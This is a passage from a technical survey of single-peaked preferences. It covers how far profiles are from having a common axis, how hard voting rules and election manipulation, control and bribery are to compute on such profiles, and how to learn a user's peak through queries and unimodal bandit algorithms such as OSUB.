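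### When no axis fits everyone

One careless ballot can rule out a common axis. In *Computational Aspects of Nearly Single-Peaked Electorates*, Erdélyi, Lackner and Pfandler (2012) imagine a large electorate whose voters all rank four candidates either a, b, c, d or d, c, b, a. Adding a single voter who ranks them a, b, d, c puts a third candidate in last place, so no axis fits any more. Real profiles seldom pass the exact test, so it is more useful to ask how far a profile is from having a common axis.

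There are several ways to measure this distance. In another of their examples, 100 voters rank five options in the order a, b, c, d, e, and another 100 rank them in reverse. One more voter ranks them a, b, c, e, d, and another ranks them e, d, c, a, b. For each measure, the table shows the smallest change that produces a common axis, and whether computers can find that minimum quickly when the axis is unknown.

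| What may change | Smallest change in the example | Finding the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Delete voters | 2 voters | NP-complete |
| Delete options for everyone | 2 options | fast |
| Delete options separately for each voter | 1 per voter | NP-complete |
| Swap neighbours in rankings, counting all swaps | 2 swaps | NP-complete |
| Swap neighbours in rankings, counting the most for any voter | 1 swap | NP-complete |
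| Let voters use different axes | 1 extra axis | fast for one extra axis, NP-complete for more |
| Merge options that every voter ranks side by side | 2 options removed | fast |

A problem is NP-complete if a fast method for solving every case of it could also be used to solve a large family of notoriously hard problems quickly. Most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

Merging suits cases in which part of the choice is a matter of taste. Elkind and colleagues give the example of a library that could be built on any of several sites along a street, with several possible designs for each site. If residents care most about the site, each person will rank the designs for any one site next to each other. Their rankings of the sites may then have a common axis even if their rankings of the designs do not.

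Bredereck, Chen and Woeginger showed that deleting voters is hard, even though deleting options is easy, by translating a problem about networks. Each junction of a road network becomes a voter, and each road gets its own three options, a, b and c. The voter at one end of the road ranks them c, a, b, the voter at the other end ranks them b, c, a, and everybody else ranks them a, b, c. Each option then comes last for somebody, so at least one of the two end voters must be deleted, unless everybody else is. All voters rank the roads' groups of options in the same order, so the groups do not interfere with one another.

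Deleting as few voters as possible is therefore equivalent to finding the fewest junctions that touch every road, a well-known NP-complete problem. This result applies to finding the exact minimum, and Elkind and colleagues report a fast method that never deletes more than twice as many voters as necessary.

These problems are much easier if the axis is known. The smallest number of voters to delete is then the number whose rankings have a valley. Finding the fewest swaps takes more work. If we build the new ranking from last place upwards, as in the earlier count of single-peaked rankings, the options left to rank always form an interval of the axis. Twenty options have only 210 intervals, so a computer can find the fewest swaps needed to rank each interval without checking all 524,288 single-peaked rankings. Erdélyi and colleagues found fast methods of this kind for all seven measures whose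 complexity they analysed with the axis given.

Majority voting can cycle even when the rankings are only a small distance from single-peaked. The earlier cycle with 101 voters depended on a single ballot, which ranked the options c, a, b. Swapping the last two options on that ballot would give everyone a common axis and make b the Condorcet winner. One ballot can create the cycle because the vote between a and b is so close. If all but k voters share an axis, the median favourite of those who share it beats any option that it leads by more than k votes among them, however the other k vote.

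Checking every ballot may also be impractical. *Testing Preferential Domains using Sampling* (Dey, Nath and Shakya, 2019) studies how many ballots one must read to judge whether a profile is nearly single-peaked. A small sample cannot reliably distinguish a large profile with one stray voter from one with two. But the sample need not grow with the electorate if one only has to decide whether deleting 5% of voters is enough to make the profile single-peaked or at least 10% must go. The proven bound on that sample's size still grows exponentially with the number of options. If the strays are options instead of voters, the sample must grow in proportion to the number of voters, because one unusual ballot, which a small sample would probably miss, can force the deletion of several options.

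### Ties and missing comparisons

People often rank only their favourites or treat some options as equally good. Fitzsimmons and Lackner (2019), in *Incomplete Preferences in Single-Peaked Electorates*, call a profile possibly single-peaked if one can complete everyone's rankings so that they share an axis.

Bartholdi and Trick's method needs only a small change to handle ties. If a voter likes a best, b and c equally, and d least, we require a, b and c to be consecutive in the common order, but we don't require this of {a, b} or {a, c}. A ballot that ranks only the top few options is handled the same way, with all the unranked options tied for last. The test still takes time proportional to nm².

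The problem becomes NP-complete if voters may give any collection of comparisons. A voter who reports only that a is better than b and c is better than d has not named any set of favourites that must sit together on the axis. Such a ranking has many possible completions, and a choice that suits one voter may rule out the axis another needs. Fitzsimmons and Lackner prove that the problem stays NP-complete even if one voter gives a full ranking. It becomes easy again when the axis is known, because one can then check each voter separately.

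### Scores with errors

Suppose a platform tries each option on each user several times and averages the scores. Even if the users' true average rewards have a common axis, the estimates may not, because a small error can reverse two options that a user likes almost equally. An exact test makes no allowance for such errors.

Ben-Porat and colleagues deal with this in a procedure called EXTRACT-ORDER, which assumes that every estimate is within ε of the true value. For each user, it sorts the options by estimated score. It requires all the options above a gap between consecutive scores to stay together only when that gap is larger than 2ε. A PQ tree then finds an order that meets all the requirements.

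The threshold is 2ε because the higher score may be too high by ε and the lower one too low by ε. A larger gap cannot come from error alone, so the user prefers everything scored above the gap to everything scored below it. Every requirement therefore holds on the true axis, so the requirements cannot contradict one another.

Here are estimates for two users, with errors of at most 0.05:

| | a | b | c | d |
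|---|---|---|---|---|
| First user | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.20 |
| Second user | 0.10 | 0.76 | 0.80 | 0.40 |

Only gaps above 0.10 count. The first user scores b at 0.90, a at 0.60, c at 0.55 and d at 0.20. The gap between c and d means {a, b, c} must stay together, but the gap between a and c is too small to require the same of {a, b}. The second user's scores require {b, c} and {b, c, d} to stay together. These sets put a and d at the ends and leave the order of b and c open, so the procedure may return either a, b, c, d or a, c, b, d.

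These estimates are not enough to determine which order is right. If the first user's true scores are 0.60 for a and 0.55 for c, only the order a, b, c, d gives both users a single peak. But the estimates are equally consistent with true scores of 0.56 for a and 0.59 for c, in which case both orders give both users a single peak.

The uncertainty does little harm here. On the axis a, c, b, d, the first user's estimates are 0.60, 0.55, 0.90 and 0.20, with a valley only 0.05 deep. Ben-Porat and colleagues prove that the estimates never have a valley deeper than 2Kε on the axis that the procedure returns, where K is the number of options. In symbols, if option j lies between i and l on that axis, every user's estimates satisfy

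score(j) ≥ min{score(i), score(l)} − 2Kε.

To prove this, suppose a user scores j below both i and l, and scores i no higher than l. If any gap between consecutive scores in the user's sorted list from i down to j were larger than 2ε, the options above that gap would include i and l but not j. The procedure would have required those options to stay together, so j could not lie between i and l. Each of these gaps is therefore at most 2ε, and there are fewer than K of them.

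The guarantee covers the worst case, in which many small gaps add up, and it weakens as options are added. In the example, it allows a valley up to 0.40 deep, eight times as deep as the actual one. With 20 options, rewards between 0 and 1, and errors of up to 0.025, it allows a valley of depth 1, so it rules out nothing. Lowering that limit to 0.25 would require cutting the error to a quarter, which takes about 16 times as many trials.

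Once it has an axis, the platform can fill in the valleys. If a score is lower than one further from the user's peak on the same side, the platform raises it to the highest such score. On the axis a, c, b, d, the first user's score for c rises from 0.55 to 0.60, and the row becomes 0.60, 0.60, 0.90, 0.20. The new table is exactly unimodal, and no score has moved by more than the depth of the deepest valley.

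The platform therefore does not need the true axis. The method that later chooses options for many users only needs a unimodal table close to the true rewards, and a wrong axis can produce one. If every score in the new table is within η of the true reward, the total for any assignment of options to U users is off by at most Uη. The assignment with the highest total in the new table is therefore at most 2Uη worse than the true best.

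The platform can recover a true axis if it collects enough data to separate all of a user's scores. Once every gap exceeds 2ε for every user, the estimated rankings are the true ones, and the procedure becomes Bartholdi and Trick's exact test. But the number of trials this takes grows with the inverse square of the smallest gap, so a user who is almost indifferent between two options can make that number very large.

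Ben-Porat and colleagues also allow for users whose true rewards do not quite fit a common axis. If the true table can be made single-peaked by changing each entry by at most γ, then running the procedure with ε + γ in place of ε always produces an axis. The platform does not need to know γ. Because a larger tolerance imposes fewer requirements, the platform can search for the smallest tolerance at which an axis exists.

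Most of the distance problems for rankings are NP-complete, but this search is fast because it is not guaranteed to find the nearest single-peaked table. If the scores contain no error, filling the valleys on the axis it finds may change an entry by up to 2Kγ, while changes of at most γ would be enough on the best axis.

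## Voting rules that become easy to compute, from 2007

Many hard computational problems about voting, including determining who won, become easier when voters' preferences are single-peaked on a common axis. The computer scientist Toby Walsh began to investigate this in 2007.

### What "NP-hard" means

Computer scientists usually call a method fast if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size, such as the square or cube. For many problems nobody knows a fast method, although a proposed answer is quick to check. Suppose five shareholders with 3, 5, 6, 8 and 10 votes want to form two camps of equal strength. Anyone can check that 6 + 10 = 3 + 5 + 8. Finding such a split, or showing that none exists, can take much longer, because each extra shareholder doubles the number of ways to form the camps.

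The shareholders' problem is NP-complete. NP is the family of yes-or-no problems for which one can quickly check the evidence for a "yes". A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP.

NP-hardness concerns the worst cases, so particular cases may still be easy. For instance, if the shareholders' numbers are small, one can list every total that a camp could reach. The list becomes too long only when the numbers have many digits.

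### Kemeny, Dodgson and Young

Three well-known voting rules are hard to compute in general:

- Kemeny's rule (1959) looks for the ranking that agrees most often with the ballots, counting every pair of options on every ballot. The option at the top of that ranking wins.
- Dodgson's rule (1876), by the mathematician better known as Lewis Carroll, counts how many swaps of neighbouring options on the ballots would make an option the Condorcet winner. The option that needs the fewest swaps wins.
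- Young's rule (1977) counts how many voters would have to leave before an option is unbeaten, meaning that no majority prefers another option to it. The option that needs the fewest departures wins.

Checking every possible ranking, or every group of voters who might leave, would take far too long, since even 100 voters can form 2¹⁰⁰ groups. Even telling whether a given option wins is NP-hard under each rule. Elkind and colleagues quote a warning from the 1989 paper that proved this for Dodgson's rule: "a candidate's mandate might have expired before it was ever recognized".

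With an odd number of voters whose preferences are single-peaked on a common axis, the winner under Dodgson's and Young's rules is easy to compute. A Condorcet winner always exists in this case, and it wins under both rules because it requires no swaps in the ballots (Dodgson) and no voters removed (Young), while every other option requires at least one of each.

It wins under Kemeny's rule too. A ranking agrees with the ballots as much as possible when it matches the majority on every pair. If the majority relation has a cycle, no ranking can do this, and the hard part is deciding which majorities to overrule. When preferences are single-peaked, the majority relation is itself a ranking, so no majority has to be overruled. Lena, Omar and Priya's ballots contain 18 comparisons, and the majority's ranking of 20, 30, 10, 45 agrees with 14 of them, more than any other ranking does.

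An even number of voters takes more work because the two middle peaks may differ, and then there is no Condorcet winner. In the earlier group of four listeners, two have the ranking 20, 10, 30 and two have 30, 20, 10, so all four agree only that 20 is better than 10.

| Length | Best Kemeny rankings with it on top | Swaps needed (Dodgson) | Departures needed to be unbeaten (Young) | Departures needed to beat every rival |
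|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 4 | 4 | impossible |
| 20 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 30 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The best Kemeny rankings are all those that put 20 above 10. In general, they are the rankings that respect every strict majority, with tied pairs in either order. Brandt, Brill and colleagues observe in *Bypassing Combinatorial Protections* (2015) that on single-peaked profiles the winners under Kemeny's and Young's rules are therefore exactly the unbeaten options, which run from one middle peak to the other.

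Dodgson's rule chooses only 20 here, so listing the unbeaten options is not enough to find its winner. Brandt and colleagues prove that every Dodgson winner is unbeaten, and that the fewest swaps an unbeaten option p needs to beat every other option can be made on at most two ballots. Some options to the left of p may tie with it. A voter who prefers the furthest of these to p must also prefer the others to p, because single-peaked preferences cannot fall and then rise again between the two. Moving p above all of them on that one ballot breaks every tie on the left. One ballot is also enough for the ties on the right. A computer can therefore try every suitable pair of ballots instead of every way of distributing swaps among all the voters.

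The last column of the table shows a stricter version of Young's rule, under which an option must beat every rival. With an even number of voters, removing one leaves an odd number, so one of the two middle peaks wins. For the earlier six voters, with peaks at 10, 10, 20, 45, 45 and 60, the strict rule chooses 20 and 45. Young's own rule also chooses 30, which is nobody's favourite and could not beat every rival no matter which voters were removed.

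Kemeny's rule is harder to compute when preferences are single-peaked on a tree rather than a line. With an odd number of voters, a Condorcet winner still exists, so the Kemeny winner is easy to find, but Elkind and colleagues report that finding the full ranking remains NP-hard. Adding an option that everybody ranks first makes any profile single-peaked on a tree with that option at the centre, and ranking the remaining options is as hard as before.

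### Hardness as a protection

Some researchers have treated computational hardness as an advantage. By the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, a voter can sometimes gain by casting a false ballot under almost every voting rule. From 1989, John Bartholdi, James Orlin, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick suggested choosing rules under which finding a successful attack is NP-hard. The attacks include manipulation, in which a coalition coordinates its ballots, and control, in which an organiser adds or removes voters or candidates. Later work added bribery, in which an outsider pays to change a limited number of ballots.

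This protection was always incomplete, since an attacker may face an easy case. *The Shield that Never Was* (Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and colleagues, 2009) shows that for many attacks the protection disappears when preferences are single-peaked.

Under plurality, choosing which candidates to add or remove is NP-hard in general, because one withdrawal can change every other candidate's vote count. When preferences are single-peaked, a withdrawal can change at most two counts, those of the candidate's neighbours on the axis. A voter whose favourite is to the left of a candidate prefers that candidate's left-hand neighbour to the candidate, and the same holds on the right, so a candidate's first-place votes depend only on the nearest rival on each side. In the earlier election, where L had 40 first-place votes, C had 25 and R had 36, removing R makes C the winner by 61 to 40.

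To help a candidate by removing as few others as possible, the organiser can try removing each unbroken block of neighbours around that candidate, then remove any rival who still has too many votes. The second step is safe because removing a candidate never lowers anyone else's count. With ten rivals on each side, there are 121 blocks to try, compared with more than a million sets of rivals. Helping a candidate by adding others takes a longer calculation along the axis, but it is also fast.

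Approval voting has a similar weakness. People approve as many options as they like, and the option with the most approvals wins. Approval ballots are single-peaked if each person's approved options form an interval of the axis. Suppose 10, 20, 30, 45 and 60 minutes have 5, 3, 4, 5 and 2 approvals, respectively. A producer who wants 30 to win outright may add two listeners from a pool of four, whose ballots are {30}, {20, 30}, {10, 20, 30} and {30, 45}.

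The nearest rival on the right is 45. To overtake it, 30 needs two more approvals from listeners who do not approve 45. Three listeners qualify, and they differ only in how far left their intervals reach. The producer picks the two whose intervals reach least far, {30} and {20, 30}, which gives 30 six approvals and 10 and 45 five each. Choosing the listener who also approves 10 would have tied 10 with 30.

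In larger cases, the producer deals first with the threatening rivals on the right, starting with the nearest, and then with those on the left. Without an axis, different extra voters may help against different rivals, and there is no safe order in which to choose them.

Brandt and colleagues use a similar method to show that bribery is easy to compute under approval voting. They also find fast methods for bribery under Kemeny's rule and for an organiser who splits the voters into two groups, whose winners then meet in a final. There are 2ⁿ ways to split n voters, but once the organiser has picked which options should win each first round, the result depends only on how many voters from each of at most nine stretches of the axis go to each group.

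### Attacks that stay hard

The hardest attacks involve voters with different weights, such as shareholders. Suppose a coalition wants P to win, and P stands between A and B on the axis. With three options, the Borda count gives two points for first place, one for second and none for last. Single-peaked voters never rank P last, so each ballot gives P at least one point and gives A and B at most two between them. A and B can't both be ahead of P, so the coalition should put P first and the leading rival last. If P is at an end of the axis, only one single-peaked ballot puts P first, so the coalition should cast that one.

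If a first place is worth three points instead of two, the shareholders can again face the NP-complete problem they started with. For example, two outsiders with 80 votes each might rank the options A, P, B and B, P, A, which gives A and B 240 points each and P 160. If the five shareholders, who have 32 votes in total, all put P first, P reaches 256. Neither rival can then gain more than 16 points without overtaking P, so the shareholders must split into two groups of 16 votes each, one ranking A second and the other B.

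Faliszewski and colleagues (2009) prove that, with three options, weighted manipulation is NP-complete exactly when second place earns more points than third and the gap between first and second is larger than the gap between second and third. Brandt and colleagues extend this classification to any number of options. Under the Borda count, the problem is easy with up to three options and NP-complete with four or more.

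Adding candidates can make manipulation easier. When each voter votes against three candidates, weighted manipulation is easy with four candidates, NP-complete with five and easy again with six or more. With seven, for example, no single-peaked ballot counts against the middle candidate, so any other candidate can win only if nobody votes against them.

Walsh showed in 2007 that weighted manipulation under instant runoff stays NP-hard on single-peaked profiles when there are at least three candidates. Bribery under Kemeny's rule also stays NP-hard when voters have both weights and prices, because the briber must still choose which voters to bribe within a budget. Elkind and colleagues report that choosing which voters to remove under the Borda count remains NP-hard even when all votes count equally.

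### A few voters off the axis

*The Complexity of Manipulative Attacks in Nearly Single-Peaked Electorates* (Faliszewski, Hemaspaandra and Hemaspaandra, 2011) studies elections with a few "mavericks", voters whose ballots do not fit the axis. Under some rules, one maverick is enough to make manipulative attacks computationally hard again.

Under the veto rule, each person votes against one option, and the option with the fewest votes against it wins. With three options and single-peaked ballots, nobody votes against the middle one. If a maverick with 16 votes does, the middle option can win only if the five shareholders cast at least 16 votes against each outer option, so they again need to split into two equal camps.

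Faliszewski and colleagues prove that weighted manipulation is NP-complete when there are between three and k + 2 options, but easy when there are at least k + 3. Single-peaked voters can vote against only the two ends of the axis, and k mavericks can vote against at most k other options. With k + 3 or more options, at least one therefore has no votes against it, so a coalition's favourite can win only if it has none either.

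Mavericks, voters whose preferences are not single-peaked, do less to make control hard to compute. If ten of the voters an organiser could add under approval voting are mavericks, the organiser can try all 1,024 ways of choosing among them and run the single-peaked method for each. This stays fast as long as the number of mavericks grows no faster than the logarithm of the input size.

Adding or removing candidates under plurality also stays easy with a fixed number of mavericks, but not if their number can grow as, for example, the square root of the input size. The problem is also easy if each ballot is at most k swaps away from fitting the axis, for fixed k, because the number of voters who rank a candidate first then depends only on the nearest k + 1 candidates on each side. If every voter may instead put any one candidate first and follow the axis only after that, the problem is NP-complete.

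### Parties and coalitions on a line

Some problems remain hard even when preferences are perfectly one-dimensional. *Computing Equilibrium Nominations in Presidential Elections* (Faliszewski, Kaźmierowski and colleagues, 2025) is about plurality elections in which each party nominates one candidate. The nominations are in equilibrium if no losing party could win by changing its own nominee. Deciding whether an equilibrium exists is NP-hard even when every voter and candidate has a position on a line and voters prefer closer candidates.

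The problem becomes easy if voters agree on the order of the parties and keep each party's candidates together, even if they disagree about the order within a party. The number of voters who rank a party's nominee first then depends only on that nominee and those of the two neighbouring parties. An agreed order of candidates helps less, because when the parties' candidates are mixed along the line, a new nominee can move a party from one end to the other and give it different neighbours.

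Barr, Hartman and colleagues (2025), in *Control for Coalitions in Parliamentary Elections*, consider an organiser who adds parties to raise a coalition's share of the vote. Voters again prefer parties closer to them on the line. Between any two neighbouring opposition parties, the organiser never needs to add more than two coalition parties, because the outermost two attract every vote that a larger group would. Each stretch between opposition parties is independent of the others, so the best plan is easy to find.

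If the organiser also wants one party to receive a set share of the coalition's votes, the problem is NP-hard when the input gives only the number of voters who hold each ranking, but easy when it lists the voters one by one. Running time is judged against the length of the input, so a method that takes longer as the number of voters grows can count as fast for the full list but not for the counts, where a few digits can represent millions of people. The problem is easy with either input if no opposition party lies between the coalition's parties.

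### When the axis must be known

If a common axis exists, one can find the winners under Kemeny's or Young's rule without knowing the axis, by counting the pairwise votes and listing the unbeaten options. The method for Dodgson's rule with an even number of voters does use the axis, to tell which ties are on which side, but one can quickly recover an axis from complete rankings, and any axis that fits them will work.

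Studies of attacks usually follow Walsh in treating the axis as public knowledge. Another version of the problem asks whether some suitable axis would let the attack succeed. Brandt and colleagues prove that, for the kinds of control they study, either both versions have a fast method or neither does.

Manipulation and bribery need more care because the altered ballots must also fit the axis, and a ballot may fit one axis but not another. Several fast methods avoid this problem. Under approval voting, a briber can have each bribed voter approve a single option, which fits every axis. With three options, a coalition can try all three possible axes.

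Faliszewski and colleagues' results on mavericks assume a known axis, and finding the axis that leaves the fewest mavericks is NP-complete. If the number of mavericks is small and fixed, one can leave out each group of that size and test whether the remaining ballots are single-peaked. When voters report only scattered comparisons, Fitzsimmons and Lackner's hardness result means that knowing an axis exists may not help in finding it. Barr and colleagues' methods need the parties' positions as well as their order, because the voters compare distances on opposite sides of the peak.

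## Learning one user's peak from few questions or noisy trials, from 2009

Knowing the axis also makes it much quicker to find one person's favourite. Suppose a producer offers 16 episode lengths and asks a listener to compare them two at a time. If the listener could rank them in any order, finding the favourite would take 15 questions, because each of the other lengths must lose at least one comparison. If the listener's preferences are single-peaked on length, four are enough.

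The producer first asks the listener to compare the two middle lengths, the eighth and the ninth. If the listener prefers the eighth, the peak must be there or further left, because anyone with a peak further right would prefer the ninth. The same reasoning applies in reverse if the listener prefers the ninth. Either answer rules out eight lengths. Three more questions of the same kind reduce the remaining eight to four, two and one, and doubling the number of lengths would add one question.

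In 1953 the statistician Jack Kiefer published a search method based on the same principle, which finds the highest point of a single-peaked function by measuring it at chosen places. One version, golden section search, keeps two measured points inside the interval that contains the peak and discards the part of the interval beyond the lower point, on the side away from the higher one. The points are spaced so that the remaining one can be reused in the next round, so each new measurement shrinks the interval to about 62% of its length. Two new measurements shrink it to 38%, whereas measuring two neighbouring points in the middle would only halve it. Halving is better when one question compares two options directly, as it does for the listener.

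### From the peak to the full ranking

In the 2009 version of his work on comparison queries, Conitzer shows how to find a person's whole ranking once the peak is known. A person's top choices always form an unbroken interval on the axis, so the next choice must be the option just to the left or just to the right of it, and one question determines which. When one side runs out, the remaining options on the other side are ranked from nearest to farthest without further questions.

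The producer first asks Ana to compare 30 minutes with 45, then 20 with 30. She prefers 30 both times, so 30 must be her peak. Her second choice must be 20 or 45, and she prefers 20. Her third must be 10 or 45, and she prefers 45. Her fourth must be 10 or 60, and she prefers 10. After five questions, the producer knows her full ranking is 30, 20, 45, 10, 60.

For m options, finding the peak takes at most log₂ m questions, rounded up, and merging the two sides takes at most m − 2 more, so 16 options need at most 18 questions. Without the single-peaked condition, there are 16! possible rankings, or about 2.1 × 10¹³. In the worst case, each answer rules out no more than half of the remaining rankings, so no method can guarantee to finish in fewer than 45 questions. By the same reasoning, the 2¹⁵ single-peaked rankings require at least 15 questions, so Conitzer's method is close to the best possible.

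Finding the full ranking still takes far more questions than finding the peak when there are many options. Suppose 101 voters must choose among 100 options on a known axis. Seven questions each, or 707 in total, reveal all the peaks and therefore the Condorcet winner. Conitzer proves that finding the majority's full ranking of m options can take at least (n + 1)m/4 questions for an odd number n of voters and an even m, which is 2,550 here. This bound holds even if the questioner can move back and forth between voters.

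The producer needs fewer questions if it knows every option's position and people rank options by distance from their ideal. Each answer then shows which side of the two options' midpoint the person's ideal is on. Sixteen options have 120 midpoints, so a binary search finds the whole ranking in at most seven questions.

If the producer does not know the axis, the first person's ranking could be anything. Once the producer has that full ranking, Conitzer's method can find the ranking of anyone else who shares the axis in at most 4m − 6 questions, where m is the number of options. An option lies between two people's peaks exactly when each of them prefers it to the other's peak, so the method can identify these options by asking questions. The two people rank them in opposite orders, so the method can copy that part from the known ranking in reverse, then insert the remaining options one at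 a time. For 100 options the limit is 394 questions, compared with at least 525 for an unrestricted ranking. For 16 options the limit is 58, but an ordinary sorting method never needs more than 49.

### When neighbours tie

Conitzer assumes that people are never indifferent between two options. Without this assumption, the search can fail even if rewards are unimodal. Suppose a listener's reward is 0.9 for 10 minutes and 0.2 for 20, 30, 45 and 60 minutes. The producer asks about 30 and 45, and the listener likes them equally. A listener whose reward is 0.9 for 60 minutes and 0.2 for the other lengths would give the same answer, so the tie does not show whether to try shorter or longer lengths. If the producer tries longer lengths after every tie, the search ends at 60 minutes, where the first listener's reward is 0.2 instead of 0.9.

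If a user has one favourite among 16 lengths and likes the other 15 equally, a comparison identifies the favourite only when it is one of the two lengths compared. Each tie rules out at most two lengths, so the search can take eight questions. With 1,000 lengths it can take 500, compared with ten when neighbouring lengths never tie.

Only flat stretches below the top cause this problem, and both Black's version of the condition and the single-plateaued one rule them out. If preferences are single-plateaued, two neighbours that tie are both favourites, so the search can stop.

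### Learning from noisy rewards

A platform often cannot ask people to compare options. It can recommend an episode and record whether the listener finishes it, but one result is weak evidence of the length they prefer, because the same person may finish an episode of a given length on some days and not on others.

This is a bandit problem, a name that comes from the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. An arm is an option whose average reward a learner can discover only by trying it. There are K arms with unknown averages μ₁, …, μ_K. At each trial the learner picks one arm and receives a random reward with that arm's average. If μ* is the highest average, and Nₖ(T) is the number of times the learner picks arm k in T trials, the expected regret is

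R(T) = Σₖ (μ* − μₖ) E[Nₖ(T)].

Regret is the reward the learner loses compared with always picking the best arm. The learner can lose reward by experimenting too little and settling on a poor arm, or by continuing to experiment after it has enough information.

When trials are noisy, comparing neighbours can take many of them, since neighbours may differ very little and halving the difference quadruples the number of trials needed to tell them apart. A search that halves the axis can also use many trials to find out which of two poor options is worse.

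According to *Multimodal Bandits* (Réveillard and Combes, 2025), Ulrich Herkenrath first studied bandits with a single peak in 1983. In 2011 Jia Yuan Yu and Shie Mannor adapted Kiefer's search to noisy rewards in an algorithm called line search elimination (LSE), which tries selected arms repeatedly and then discards part of the axis. Combes and Proutiere point out in *Unimodal Bandits* (2014) that LSE fixes its sampling schedule in advance, so it may spend too long on arms that are plainly bad.

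Combes and Proutiere define unimodality on a graph whose links join neighbouring arms. There must be one best arm, and every other arm must have a path to it along which the average reward rises at every step. On a line, this means that the averages strictly rise up to the best arm and strictly fall after it. The learner knows the graph but not the averages.

The graph need not come from a natural order. *Solving Bernoulli Rank-One Bandits with Unimodal Thompson Sampling* (Trinh, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a website testing buttons with different shapes and colours. The chance of a click is the product of one number for the shape and one for the colour. If two designs are neighbours whenever they share a shape or a colour, a rising path leads from any design to the best one by changing first to the best shape and then to the best colour. This requires all the numbers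 for shapes, or all those for colours, to be above zero. With four shapes and four colours, the best design has six neighbours among the 15 alternatives.

### Why only the neighbours count in the long run

Combes and Proutiere prove a limit on how well any reasonable learner can do. "Reasonable" here means that regret grows more slowly than any power of T, whatever the averages are, as long as they are unimodal on the graph. As T grows, the regret of such a learner is at least about

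ln T × Σ (μ* − μₖ) / I(μₖ, μ*),

where the sum covers only the neighbours of the best arm. For yes-or-no rewards, such as whether someone finishes an episode,

I(p, q) = p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

I(p, q) is the average evidence that one trial of an arm with average p gives against the hypothesis that its average is q. A learner needs about ln T units of evidence before it can safely neglect arm k, which takes about ln T / I(μₖ, μ*) trials. Each of those trials loses μ* − μₖ on average. Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved the corresponding result for unrelated arms in 1985, where the sum runs over every arm except the best.

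The learner must keep testing each neighbour of the arm that appears best, because that neighbour could be the true best and the averages would still have one peak. An arm two steps away could be the best only if the arm in between were also better than the apparent best. Enough evidence against the arm in between therefore rules out every arm beyond it as well.

In this example, nine arms have yes-or-no rewards with averages of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, so there are two arms at each distance from the best one. The table gives the minimum for each arm, as a multiple of ln T, when the learner does not know the axis.

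| Steps from the best arm | Average reward | Trials | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4 | 49.7 | 4.97 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 12.2 | 2.43 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 5.2 | 1.56 |
| 4 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 1.09 |

The regret for all eight inferior arms adds up to about 20.1 ln T, of which the two neighbours account for about 9.9 ln T. For 10,000 trials, the formulas give about 185 and 91 units of lost reward.

Knowing that there is a single peak therefore only halves the regret, even though it removes six of the eight arms from the sum. The removed arms would have added less regret than the peak's neighbours, because an arm twice as far below the best adds twice as much regret per trial but takes only about a quarter as many trials to reject, so its total regret is roughly half as large. The neighbours are the closest rivals, and a learner has to test them whether or not it knows the axis.

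The gain is larger when the distant arms are nearly as good as the neighbours. If the averages on each side were 0.40, 0.39, 0.38 and 0.37, the sum over all arms would be about 34.8. The neighbours would still contribute 9.9, so using the axis would cut the regret to less than a third. Adding more arms with averages that fall this slowly would increase the gain further.

### OSUB and its rivals

Combes and Proutiere's algorithm, OSUB ("optimal sampling for unimodal bandits"), reaches the lower bound for yes-or-no rewards. At each trial it follows these steps:

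1. Find the leader, which is the arm with the highest average reward so far.
2. Count how many times this arm has been the leader. On a line, pick the leader itself the first, fourth, seventh time and so on. On other graphs, the interval is one more than the largest number of neighbours any arm has.
3. Otherwise, calculate an optimistic estimate for the leader and each of its neighbours, and pick the arm with the highest estimate.

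The optimistic estimate is the highest average still plausible given the arm's results. If an arm has an observed average of p after t trials, and the leader has led ℓ times, the estimate is the largest q for which t × I(p, q) is at most ln ℓ plus a small correction. Suppose ℓ is 1,000 and an arm's observed average is 0.4. Without the correction, its estimate is about 0.66 after 50 trials and 0.48 after 500. The algorithm thus returns to arms it has tried only a few times, but picks a well-tested inferior arm less and less often.

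If the leader is not the best arm, one of its neighbours has a higher true average. OSUB keeps trying that neighbour until its observed average overtakes the leader's, then searches around the new leader, climbing towards the peak. Combes and Proutiere's upper bound on its regret has one part that grows with ln T and depends on the number of neighbours, and another that grows with the total number of arms but not with T.

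They tested OSUB on 17 arms whose averages rise from 0.1 to 0.9 and fall back to 0.1. Over 50 runs of 100,000 trials, OSUB lost about 69 units of reward on average. KL-UCB, which uses similar optimistic estimates for all the arms, lost about 265. LSE lost about 11,500, although it assumes a single peak. LSE becomes competitive when there are almost as many arms as trials. In a test with 50,000 trials, it beat OSUB only with more than about 30,000 arms.

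OSUB can also follow a listener whose tastes change, by using only the most recent trials. Combes and Proutiere prove that the average loss per trial then approaches zero as tastes change more slowly, provided that neighbouring arms are not almost equal too much of the time.

Other algorithms replace the optimistic estimates with Thompson sampling, a method from 1933. For yes-or-no rewards, the learner starts by treating every possible average for each arm as equally likely, and updates this belief after each trial. It then draws one random value for each arm from its current belief about that arm, and picks the arm with the highest value. The draws for an arm with few trials vary widely, so the learner sometimes picks that arm even if its observed average is low.

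Paladino, Trovò and colleagues (2016), in *Unimodal Thompson Sampling for Graph-Structured Arms*, limited the draws to the leader and its neighbours, and kept the rule that sometimes forces a pick of the leader. Trinh and colleagues found that the original proof did not properly limit how often an inferior arm could lead, because the averages compared might come from very few trials. They gave a new proof that the method reaches the lower bound on any graph for yes-or-no rewards, and showed that the forced picks could come at any fixed interval of two or more. Yang, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Thompson Sampling for Unimodal Bandits*, removed the forced picks and kept the long-run guarantee. Saber, Ménard and Maillard (2021), in *Indexed Minimum Empirical Divergence for Unimodal Bandits*, reached the bound with another method that tries only the leader and its neighbours.

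All these methods depend on finding a better neighbour whenever the leader is not the best arm. The algorithm in *MINTS* (Wang, 2026) instead assumes, for each arm, that it is the best, and finds the unimodal averages that best fit all the results so far. The better the fit, the more likely the algorithm is to pick that arm next. Wang proves that, in the long run, the regret again depends only on the neighbours. The proof allows flat stretches, as long as there is a single best arm.

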